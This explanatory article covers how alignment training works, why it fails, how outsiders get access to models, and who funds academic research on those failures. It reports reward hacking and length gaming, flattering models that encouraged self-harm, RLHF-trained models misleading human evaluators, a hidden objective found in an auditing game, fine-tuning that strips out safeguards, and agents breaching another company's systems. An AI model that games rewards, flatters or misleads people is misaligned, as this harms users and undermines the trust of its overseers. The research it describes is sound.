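# Publicly Funded Academic Research on How Alignment Training Fails

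## How companies train models to behave, and what outsiders can test

After a language model has learned to predict text, AI companies use alignment training to make it helpful, honest and unwilling to do harm. This training is why a chatbot answers questions instead of rambling, and why it refuses requests for help with a weapon. It also fails in recurring ways. For example, trained models flatter their users, or stop refusing harmful requests after a little further training. University researchers have often explained such failures, mostly through experiments on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, inspect and retrain. Governments funded some of that research, but companies and philanthropies also funded much of it. Companies also found some of the failures first, so how much credit public funding deserves varies from case to case.

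### The training stages

Companies first pretrain a model on an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the web, adjusting its parameters (also called weights) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The result is a base model, which only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Prompted with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. The Allen Institute for AI trained the same base model further to make Tülu 3 405B, which named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

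Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts that change. The company collects example answers and trains the model to imitate them, using the same next-token objective as before but scoring only the answer, not the user's question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write answers, and the training set covered about 13,000 prompts. The company wanted a model that would help users with their tasks, not fabricate or mislead, and not cause physical, psychological or social harm.

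Writing a good answer takes time, and it is easier to judge which of two answers is better, so the next stage collects comparisons. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result reflects the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, rather than human values in general.

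A reward model turns the comparisons into a score. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, links those numbers to human choices:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it, and r(x, y) is the score that the reward model gives to answer y. The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), converts any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if y₁ scores one point higher and 88% if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as likely as possible, by minimising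 the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the preferred answer in a pair and y⁻ is the rejected one.

The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. It also contains no term for truth or safety. The score is a rough prediction of human approval. When OpenAI tested its reward models on contractors whose choices were not used in training, the models picked the preferred answer 69.6% of the time.

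Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. The model generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the usual objective, which in slightly simplified notation is:

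maximise over π:  E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x))

The model under training is π, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives answer y after prompt x. The starting model, normally the SFT model, is π₀, and it stays fixed. E is an average over prompts from the training set and answers that π generates. KL is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's probabilities over next words differ from another's; here it equals the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the answers π generates. The company chooses β, a positive number that sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become twice as likely as it was at the start loses about 0.07 points of reward, and one that has become 200 times as likely loses about 0.53.

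That penalty is there because the reward model learned from answers like the starting model's, and its scores are unreliable for answers that differ greatly from those. It also keeps the model from narrowing to a few high-scoring answers. The training method worked well enough to spread quickly. OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

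The RLHF loop takes a lot of computing power because it keeps several models running at once and needs new answers throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, developed a simpler method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The objective above has an exact solution, which they used to express the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. DPO can therefore train the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Builders of open models, who seldom had a company's budget, widely adopted DPO from late 2023.

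The training that leading companies run in late 2026 is more complex than the sequence of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning that Lu, Fang and colleagues (2025) call the industry standard in *Alignment and Safety in Large Language Models*, a university-led survey. Lambert describes many rounds of training with several methods. AI judges that follow written principles now supply part of the feedback. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a checker confirms that a mathematical answer is right, takes a growing share of the computing. Some developers train separate specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and merge their skills into one model. SFT and learning from preferences remain part of this longer process, so experiments that isolate one stage are still relevant to current models, though a finished model reflects the combined effects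 of all the stages.

### What counts as a failure

An alignment training failure occurs when alignment training succeeds by its own measure but leaves or creates behaviour that it was meant to prevent. The measure may be a falling training loss, a rising reward, or a low harmful-answer rate (the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with). A run that fails the company's own tests does not count, because the company can see the problem and start again.

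Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the related term "failure mode" for a condition in which a safety technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They point out that RLHF assumes that human raters recognise good performance and that the reward model accurately represents their preferences. Either assumption can fail while the reward keeps rising. InstructGPT had a gap of this sort built in, because OpenAI prioritised helpfulness during training but asked its contractors to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness when they judged the finished model.

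A model that gets a sum wrong because it never learned the arithmetic lacks ability, which is not an alignment problem. If it gets the sum right and then drops the answer when the user objects, it had the ability, and its training may be the cause. Outputs alone do not always show which kind of failure occurred. Ouyang and colleagues could not measure honesty directly because that would require comparing a model's answer with what it "believes", so they measured truthfulness instead.

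Misuse concerns the user's purpose. A fraudster who has a model polish an ordinary-looking business letter misuses it, even if its training has not failed. Misuse and training failure overlap when a model trained to refuse a request complies with a reworded version. Deliberately removing an open-weight model's safeguards is also misuse. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that benign fine-tuning can also bring out harmful behaviour that the user did not intend.

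Outsiders find it hardest to distinguish the model's behavior from that of the filters around it. Many chat products run separate classifiers that screen the prompt before the model receives it, or the answer before the user does. If a harmful answer gets past such a filter, the filter has failed, even if the model has too, and a refusal may come from the filter alone. In 2023 Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, declined to explain how to kill all the Python processes on a server, apparently because of the word "kill". Lambert warns against blaming training alone for refusals like this one, because they also depend on deployment settings such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

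### Open weights and paid interfaces

A researcher who holds the weights can settle many of these questions. The filters are either absent or quick to switch off. If the developer has also released the base version, the researcher can give both versions the same prompt and see what the later training changed. The researcher can also record the model's internal activity while it generates an answer, compute the exact probability of any answer (including ones it would almost never give), and train the model further to see which behaviours survive. Some of this can be seen even in small models. One of Lambert's exercises fine-tunes a base model with about a billion parameters and prints its answers every 50 steps. At step 0 the model rambles and repeats the prompt, and within a few hundred steps it answers concisely and stops.

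Downloaded weights also stay the same, so another laboratory can repeat an experiment on an identical model years later. Repeating the developer's own training run requires the data, code and settings, which the Tülu 3 team published. Most developers of open-weight models release the weights but not the training data.

Through a paid interface, outsiders can send prompts to a model and read its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access. It is enough for running test sets, attacks written by people, and automated trial-and-error attacks. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the words in an answer, and some let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers without holding a copy. Outsiders need access to the model's internals to study its internal activity or to search for attacks using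 its gradients, which show how each small change would alter its output.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, using only the plain interface, as the necessary minimum because its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. That is an advantage over experiments on an open-weight model, which may differ from anything the public uses. Casper, Kolt and colleagues counter that there are far too many possible prompts to search, and that queries do not let anyone study a filter separately from the rest of the system. Both points hold, so testing through an interface can establish that a product misbehaves but is much less able to show why.

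The value of access to a model's internals depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to an interface did not. In their own experiments, they trained small neural networks to detect lies told by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, and varied how much of each model the detectors could access. Access to the first hidden layer helped most, and deeper access added little. On kinds of lie absent from the detectors' training data, more computing power improved detection, but more access did not always help.

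Companies give selected evaluators only slightly better terms than ordinary customers get. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, outside evaluators can typically query a model, receive limited technical information that they often cannot verify, and have only days for testing. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Access remained limited even after a serious incident. When autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers worked through seven questions agreed beforehand, could not query the main model involved, and had to let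 OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

With few exceptions, companies do not release their training data, reward models or intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved between training stages. An outsider who finds flattery in a commercial chatbot therefore cannot check whether the comparisons, the reward model or the reinforcement learning introduced it. Researchers usually rebuild the suspect stage on an open-weight model and see whether the same symptom appears. This can show that a mechanism is real, but researchers can only infer whether it also operates in the company's product. Sometimes the product is no longer available to test. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update of GPT-4o after outside evaluation identified excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm, and nobody outside the company had a copy of the weights.

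### Who does the research

University laboratories do much of the open-weight work. Governments fund part of it through grants, and some also employ researchers directly, as Britain does at the AI Security Institute. Philanthropies fund both universities and non-profit research groups such as the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI. Companies train the models, run their own safety teams and write papers with academics. Researchers from these groups often publish together, so a university address on a paper is poor evidence of who paid for it. The 2026 paper by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues has 22 authors, including academics from MIT, Stanford and Princeton, staff of the AI Security Institute, members of both non-profit groups and an employee of Hugging Face. One author lists both the Institute and the University of Oxford.

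## Which research counts as publicly funded, and who pays for it

Academic papers usually end with acknowledgements listing the grants, fellowships and gifts that supported the authors. These lists are the best public evidence of who paid for the research, but they rarely give amounts and often connect the money to a person rather than an experiment. Whether a finding counts as publicly funded therefore depends on how the term is defined.

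### Three meanings of "publicly funded"

In the narrowest sense, research is publicly funded if its authors name a grant from a government body. For American work on alignment training, that body is usually the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that supports most fields of basic research. Military agencies also fund some of this work, mainly the Office of Naval Research (ONR) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). NSF requires researchers to acknowledge its support in resulting publications, so a paper that lists no NSF grant probably had none.

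Public salaries support more research than the grants listed in papers show, because a state university or government laboratory can employ researchers whose papers list no grant. The British government, for instance, pays the AI Security Institute staff who worked on the 2026 paper by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people, is harder to classify. It has no funding statement between its conclusion and its references, where one would normally appear. Two of its nine authors were at Tsinghua University and two at the University of California, Berkeley, both state universities, and three were at Anthropic. MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers that depends largely on charitable money, lists the lead author as a fellow. The research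 is publicly funded if salaries at state universities count, but otherwise there is no sign that it was.

The state may also pay for computers and buildings. Federal grants to private universities such as Princeton and Stanford normally include a share for overheads such as building upkeep, even when the grant is for one professor's research. Government computing schemes also exist, but the acknowledgements of the best-known papers on alignment training failures do not mention them. Where those acknowledgements name a supplier of computing, it is a university, a non-profit group or OpenAI.

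If research counted as publicly funded whenever it used publicly paid staff or public facilities, the category would include nearly everything universities produce, even research that a company largely paid for. Requiring a named public grant is a more useful test, although it gives some odd results.

### Two papers from one university

In 2024, two groups centred on Princeton released papers about how alignment training fails. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) explains why DPO can make preferred answers less likely, a failure it names likelihood displacement. The paper acknowledges support from NSF, ONR and DARPA, so it looks like a clear product of federal funding.

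However, all of that money went to individual authors, and four of the six had federal support. Sadhika Malladi and Sanjeev Arora list the three agencies and the Simons Foundation, a private charity. Danqi Chen lists an NSF grant and a fellowship from the Sloan Foundation, another charity. Boris Hanin lists three NSF grants and a Sloan fellowship. The lead author, Noam Razin, lists only the Zuckerman STEM Leadership Program, which is philanthropic, and Adithya Bhaskar lists a private fellowship.

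The other paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), argued that refusal training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. It lists no federal agency among its funders. Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda had a grant from OpenAI, and Qi also had a Princeton fellowship. Prateek Mittal had a grant from Princeton's engineering school, and Peter Henderson had one from a programme at Georgetown University. Princeton and the Center for AI Safety provided the computing. The version published at a leading machine learning conference in 2025 lists the same support.

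Three of the eight authors worked at Google DeepMind. The company contributed their salaries, which acknowledgements do not normally record. If public salaries count towards the state's share of a finding, company salaries should count towards industry's.

Judged by the grants they name, Razin and colleagues did publicly funded research and Qi and colleagues did not. That division looks less natural given the second group's earlier work. According to *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, an article for Princeton (O'Regan, 2025), Mittal, Henderson and Qi helped to identify an attack in 2023 that abuses the option to train a model on custom data. Mittal acknowledged two NSF grants, an Army research institute, and awards from ONR and the Army Research Office for that work. None of these appears in the 2024 paper, which offers an explanation of why the attack works. Counting only named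 grants would therefore class the work on the attack as publicly funded and the explanation as private, though both came from the same laboratory. Mittal's grants may have run out in between, or may not have paid for any of the later work.

University press offices make the link between funding and research sound closer than it is. O'Regan says the OpenAI grant and the others partly funded "the work", but the paper links most of them to particular authors. Something similar may have happened at Stanford with research on how flattering chatbots affect their users. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), ends with declarations about ethics approval and data but none about funding. When Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the research in *Science*, Stanford University (2026) announced that NSF had funded it. The announcement is good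 evidence of federal support, but it does not show whether the money paid for the experiments, a doctoral student's stipend or part of a professor's time.

### What the acknowledgements list

Other well-known research in this area had mixed funding. In 2023, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin showed that much of the apparent improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They had an NSF grant, a grant from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), and gifts from Salesforce and Amazon. In 2022, another group trained AI agents on faulty rewards in simulated traffic and epidemics. One member had support from NSF and Open Philanthropy, and another had a fellowship from the bank JP Morgan. Rafailov and colleagues, who developed DPO, combined an ONR grant with money and computing from Stanford. Two of them were also fellows of CIFAR, a Canadian research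 organisation with public and private backers.

| Research | State funders named | Other funders named |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood displacement: Razin and colleagues | NSF, ONR, DARPA | Simons and Sloan foundations; two private fellowships |
| Shallow safety alignment: Qi and colleagues | None | OpenAI; Center for AI Safety; Princeton; Georgetown |
| Fine-tuning that removes safeguards (2023) | NSF, ONR, US Army, a Virginia state initiative | OpenAI; an Amazon partnership; Open Philanthropy; a Schmidt award; Princeton |
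| RLHF and answer length (2023) | NSF | Open Philanthropy; Salesforce; Amazon |
| Faulty rewards in simulations (2022) | NSF | Open Philanthropy; JP Morgan |
| The DPO method: Rafailov and colleagues | ONR | Stanford; CIFAR |
| Misleading human evaluators: Wen and colleagues | No statement | No statement |
| Effects of flattery on users: Cheng and colleagues | NSF, according to Stanford | None |

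Six of the eight papers had at least one American government funder, and NSF funded five of those. Three of the six also had company funding, as did the research on shallow safety alignment, which had no government funder. Only the research on flattery has the government as its sole known funder. These are prominent papers rather than a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. Still, a simple division into public and private research would misdescribe most of the best-known results.

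Few of the grants had anything to do with alignment training. An NSF award number begins with the last two digits of the year in which the researchers applied. The four awards that Razin and colleagues identify by number date from 2018, 2021 and 2022, and three of them came from NSF's mathematics division. DPO first appeared in May 2023, so the researchers cannot have applied for these awards to study its failures. The two NSF grants to Mittal that supported work on the 2023 fine-tuning attack date from 2015 and 2017, years before OpenAI trained InstructGPT.

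The history of DPO is similar. The ONR grant behind it dates from 2020, and the Stanford seed money came from a scheme on generative AI in education. ONR helped pay for researchers who invented the method and for others who later explained one of its failures, but it commissioned neither result. Agencies often fund basic research by backing people and broad questions, which lets researchers move to a new problem when one appears.

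### Programmes for AI safety

Governments have also created programmes whose stated purpose is AI safety. In 2023, NSF announced the first awards from its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, totalling $10.9 million. The programme was partly philanthropic, as NSF ran it in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

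A "learning-enabled system" is any machine whose behaviour depends partly on what it has learned from data. Most of the 11 projects concerned machines that act in the physical world. A Princeton team planned a supervisor system to monitor self-driving cars and home robots and intervene when they become unsafe. Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked on power systems, and the University of Virginia planned to use rare but realistic road scenarios to expose faults in autonomous vehicle software. Several other groups sought mathematical safety guarantees for reinforcement learning, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed methods for detecting inputs unlike the training data.

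Two projects dealt with generative AI. Harvard planned theoretical work on checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT. A team from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois proposed algorithms to test and enforce safety constraints on systems that generate sequences, including language models. Human feedback, refusal training and flattery do not appear in NSF's summaries. The programme may still have helped researchers who later studied those problems, but its first awards mainly funded work on robots, vehicles and control systems.

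Britain's programme is closer to the subject. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes an international fund, launched in 2025, that awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. Recipients could also get cloud computing, credits for commercial models, and advice from the Institute's alignment researchers. Private investors offered venture capital to projects with commercial potential.

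The fund has 16 listed backers, and only five are plainly government bodies: the British, Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes and two British research funders. Four are companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), and the rest are CIFAR, charitable funders and investment funds. The Institute's list doesn't show how much each backer contributed. A university group that used a grant from the fund to expose a failure in an OpenAI model could truthfully call the research publicly funded, even though OpenAI had helped pay for it.

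That arrangement gives academics more money and better access to models than a government grant alone might, but it also means that companies help fund research on their own products. Nothing in the published terms suggests that the companies can suppress results, but their involvement means that publicly funded research is not necessarily independent.

The fund is too new to have paid for any of the research in the table, and it may not last in its present form. The UK AI Security Institute considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. This uncertainty matters to university groups because a doctoral student needs several years of support, which a single round of grants may not cover.

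### Why counts and totals disagree

The Alignment Project made more than five times as many awards as NSF's first round but gave out a little over three times as much money.

Funding is harder to compare between papers than between programmes. Razin and colleagues list four NSF awards by number, and the paper on the 2023 fine-tuning attack lists five. A count of grants would therefore show nine from NSF and only one from OpenAI, for the work on shallow safety alignment. But this count does not measure how much money each funder gave. An NSF award may support a laboratory for years and appear in dozens of unrelated papers, while a smaller grant may pay for most of one project. The count also has to omit some support, because Malladi and Arora name their funding agencies without giving award numbers.

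Counting acknowledgements understates philanthropic funding more than government funding. Open Philanthropy appears in three of the eight sets of acknowledgements, which suggests that philanthropy plays a supporting role. But charities also pay for non-profit laboratories, mentoring programmes and shared computing, and those contributions are easy to miss. For example, the acknowledgements in the paper by Wen and colleagues list no charitable support, even though the lead author was a fellow of MATS, one such mentoring programme.

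A funder's yearly total captures spending that no paper mentions, but it overcounts by including work on other subjects. A total for AI safety would include all $10.9 million of NSF's first awards, although nine of the 11 projects were not about generative AI. A large charity's total may also include policy research, conferences and training courses. NSF and its philanthropic partners could each report the same awards from joint programmes, so adding up the funders' totals could count some money twice.

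A paper's acknowledgements are a better guide than funding totals to who paid for a particular finding. Totals are more useful for judging how many researchers a funder could support, if they exclude unrelated projects and double counting. Neither shows how much public money went into discovering alignment training failures.

### The case for giving public money the credit

Public funding can be credited with a finding only if a public grant paid for the work, the work would not have happened otherwise, and companies did not already know the result. The finding must also be correct, which is not always settled. For example, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind a paper by Wen and colleagues, and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs may account for much of the paper's evidence.

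The premise that a public grant paid for the work is safest for the research on flattery, where NSF is the only known funder. It fails for shallow safety alignment unless one counts earlier grants to the same laboratory. For the research on likelihood displacement, most of the grants supported people and began before the problem was known, and the work also had private funding. Those grants are still relevant, because researchers' time is a large part of the cost of such work, and a grant that pays for a professor's time and students contributes to whatever they study. However, the acknowledgements do not show that the government paid for the whole result.

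It is much harder to establish that the work would not have happened without public funding, because the direct costs were often low enough for someone else to cover. In one experiment on flattery, 800 people each received $4 for talking to a chatbot about a conflict in their own lives. That came to $3,200, plus smaller payments to people who did not qualify. The Texas group trained each of its RLHF models in less than a day on two graphics processors, and a modest company gift could have paid for either project.

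The two Princeton papers also weaken the premise. They addressed related problems in the same year, but one group had federal grants and the other had money from OpenAI, the university and non-profit sources. A defender of public funding can reply that the second group attracted that money because earlier federal grants had helped to build the laboratory and train its members. That is plausible, particularly given Mittal's record, but a list of acknowledgements cannot confirm a claim about how researchers develop over many years. Better evidence would come from comparing what researchers studied after narrowly winning a grant with what similar researchers studied after narrowly missing one. Without such a comparison, the evidence shows at most that public money made some of this research easier or quicker to do.

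Whether companies already knew the result depends on what counts as the result. Razin and colleagues cite six earlier papers that had noticed preferred answers becoming less likely during training. They explained the effect and showed that it could undo a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues credit earlier researchers with noticing that alignment training acts mostly on the start of an answer. Three of their co-authors were at Google DeepMind, so at least one company learned of the finding as early as the academics did. OpenAI had already withdrawn an overly flattering version of GPT-4o when Cheng and colleagues released their preprint in October 2025. The flattery was already known by then, and the preprint added evidence of how it affects users.

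The 2023 fine-tuning attack comes closest to satisfying the premise. The researchers told OpenAI about it before publishing, and reported that, as far as they knew, their attacks had not triggered the company's safeguards. This does not prove that OpenAI was unaware of the weakness, which it may have judged tolerable or already been preparing to fix.

Outsiders can rarely rule out such private knowledge, so the strict form of this premise is almost impossible to prove. It may also be too demanding. If a company keeps quiet about a failure it knows of, its customers, competitors and regulators can still learn about it from an academic paper. It is reasonable to give public funding some of the credit for making a failure public and explaining it, even if a company saw it first. Showing that the research told companies something new requires separate evidence for each finding.

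## Reward models that score the wrong thing

Proxy over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising a model's score while the quality the score is meant to measure stalls or falls. Researchers often call it reward hacking, or cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In RLHF, the reward model supplies the score. Moderate training on that score usually improves a model's answers. Further training can raise the score without improving the answers, and a developer who watches only the score will still see steady progress.

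### A worked example

Suppose answer A has 100 words and a quality of 7, and answer B has 300 words and a quality of 6. The reward model should score quality alone, but it also adds 0.01 points per word. A scores 7 + 1 = 8 and B scores 6 + 3 = 9, so training pushes the language model towards longer and worse answers.

How far it pushes depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty. The exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results to add up to one. If A and B are the only possible answers and the starting model gives each a 50% chance, the outcome is:

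| | Chance of answer B | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 8.50 | 6.50 |
| Strong penalty (β = 1) | 73% | 8.73 | 6.27 |
| Weak penalty (β = 0.1) | Over 99.9% | 9.00 | 6.00 |

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes a general form of this error as r = αq + (1 − α)s. Here q is true quality, s is a feature that earned reward in the training data without making answers better, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the reward tracks quality. In one of the paper's cases, RLHF lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive beforehand. Length could easily cause this, because good answers are often longer than bad ones. A reward model that relies on length can rank ordinary answers well and go wrong only when training starts to produce padding.

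### Noisy labels and badly written rewards

Human raters make mistakes and disagree with one another, so the labels that train a reward model contain noise. Noise alone slows improvement without reversing it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analysed a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, with both following a normal distribution. On average, each extra point of score then brings this much extra quality:

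Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and noise vary equally, quality rises by half a point for every point of score. The fraction is always positive, so under simple noise quality should never fall as the score rises. It did fall in experiments by Gao and colleagues, so simple noise could not be the whole explanation.

A person can also write down the wrong reward. For example, a city that wants shorter commutes might reward its traffic software for high average speed. More data will not correct that formula, whereas a learned reward model usually improves with more comparisons. A wrong formula can cause over-optimisation, but doesn't always.

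In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan (Caltech), Bhatia and Steinhardt (both Berkeley) trained agents of increasing size on nine deliberately wrong rewards in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. Some of the rewards gave a goal the wrong weight, some replaced it with a related measure, and one covered only part of the road network. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned more of the reward they were trained on and less of the true reward.

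In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once the agents passed a certain size. One traffic simulation, in which cars joined a highway from a ramp, rewarded agents for high average speed instead of short commutes. Smaller agents merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp so that the cars on the highway, which outnumbered them, never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but the average commute time also rose because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

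A designer could not have reliably caught this by checking whether the written and true rewards were correlated, because in most of the simulations they remained positively correlated even in agents that exploited the difference. Pan and colleagues also tried several automatic detectors, and each did little better than chance on at least one task.

These agents were small networks that did not process language. Their results showed that greater capability can make a flawed reward more harmful, but the same pattern has not appeared in later experiments on language models.

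### OpenAI's measurement

The first careful measurement of over-optimisation in language models came from a company. OpenAI researchers had reported the problem by 2020, when a model they had trained too hard against a reward model wrote summaries that people judged to be worse. Measuring the problem in detail would have required many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues, all at OpenAI, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the team used to train and test smaller reward models. They then optimised language models against these smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

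The gold score rose, peaked and fell. The team described the curve with two formulas, one for each way of using a reward model:

Best-of-n sampling:  R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning:  R = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Best-of-n sampling means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. By the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. The team chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still held at 60,000.

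Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. A stronger KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, although the team warned that this might depend on their settings. A language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, in contrast to the simulated drivers. The main weakness of the design is that the gold model is itself a reward model, so a fall in its score does not prove that people would like the answers less.

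Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), all at MIT, have since extended the measurement using open-weight models. Their paper, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asks how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. K should therefore grow only as fast as log M. Going from 500 comparisons to 250,000 doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

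### Rewarding length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), based mainly at the University of Texas at Austin, examined what RLHF had been improving in practice. Earlier researchers, including some at OpenAI, had noticed that answers grew longer during RLHF, but mostly treated this as a side effect of the training algorithm. Singhal's group traced the added length to the reward models. They trained Llama-7B, an open-weight model, on three datasets. WebGPT contains general questions with human ratings, and Stack contains technical questions with users' upvotes as the preferences. RLCD contains conversations for which a model was instructed to write both the good and the bad answers.

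To separate the effect of length from other effects, the group sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. They attributed any gain in reward not found within the bands to the shift towards longer answers. They also ran RLHF with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length, then used language models imitating human raters to compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's.

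| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after RLHF (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain explained by length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate after ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after rewarding length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight starting-model answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The estimate that length explains 98% of the gain on WebGPT is less reliable than it looks, because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, length explained 85% of the gain. The share for Stack may be low because its answers were already close to the maximum length.

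A reward based only on length did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences. Even if the simulated raters favoured length, that cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Length training must therefore have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and so forced the model to add description. Beating the starting model is thus weak evidence that a reward model has captured what people value, and in later experiments some models seemed to improve even on random rewards.

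No countermeasure worked in all three settings. The group tried a stronger KL penalty, a direct penalty on length, rescaled rewards, and leaving overlong answers out of training. These often made answers shorter than ordinary RLHF did, but the answers were still longer than the starting model's, and some runs failed to learn at all.

Changing the preference data worked better, though only on Stack. The group balanced the data so that the preferred answer was shorter as often as it was longer. On Stack, the resulting model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before RLHF, and beat those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely better than chance. On RLCD, it hardly weakened the link between length and reward, and the resulting model lost to ordinary RLHF.

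The original data favored longer answers only mildly. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the recorded preference in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. But the reward models could not confidently rank most pairs, and their confident predictions closely followed length, even when they were wrong. A small number of easy examples may therefore have had a large influence on the reward models.

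### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), a group that included two of DPO's inventors, found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is not immune to a faulty reward model, even though it trains a language model directly on preferences. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven strengths of KL penalty and used GPT-4 to measure how often the model's summary beat a human one.

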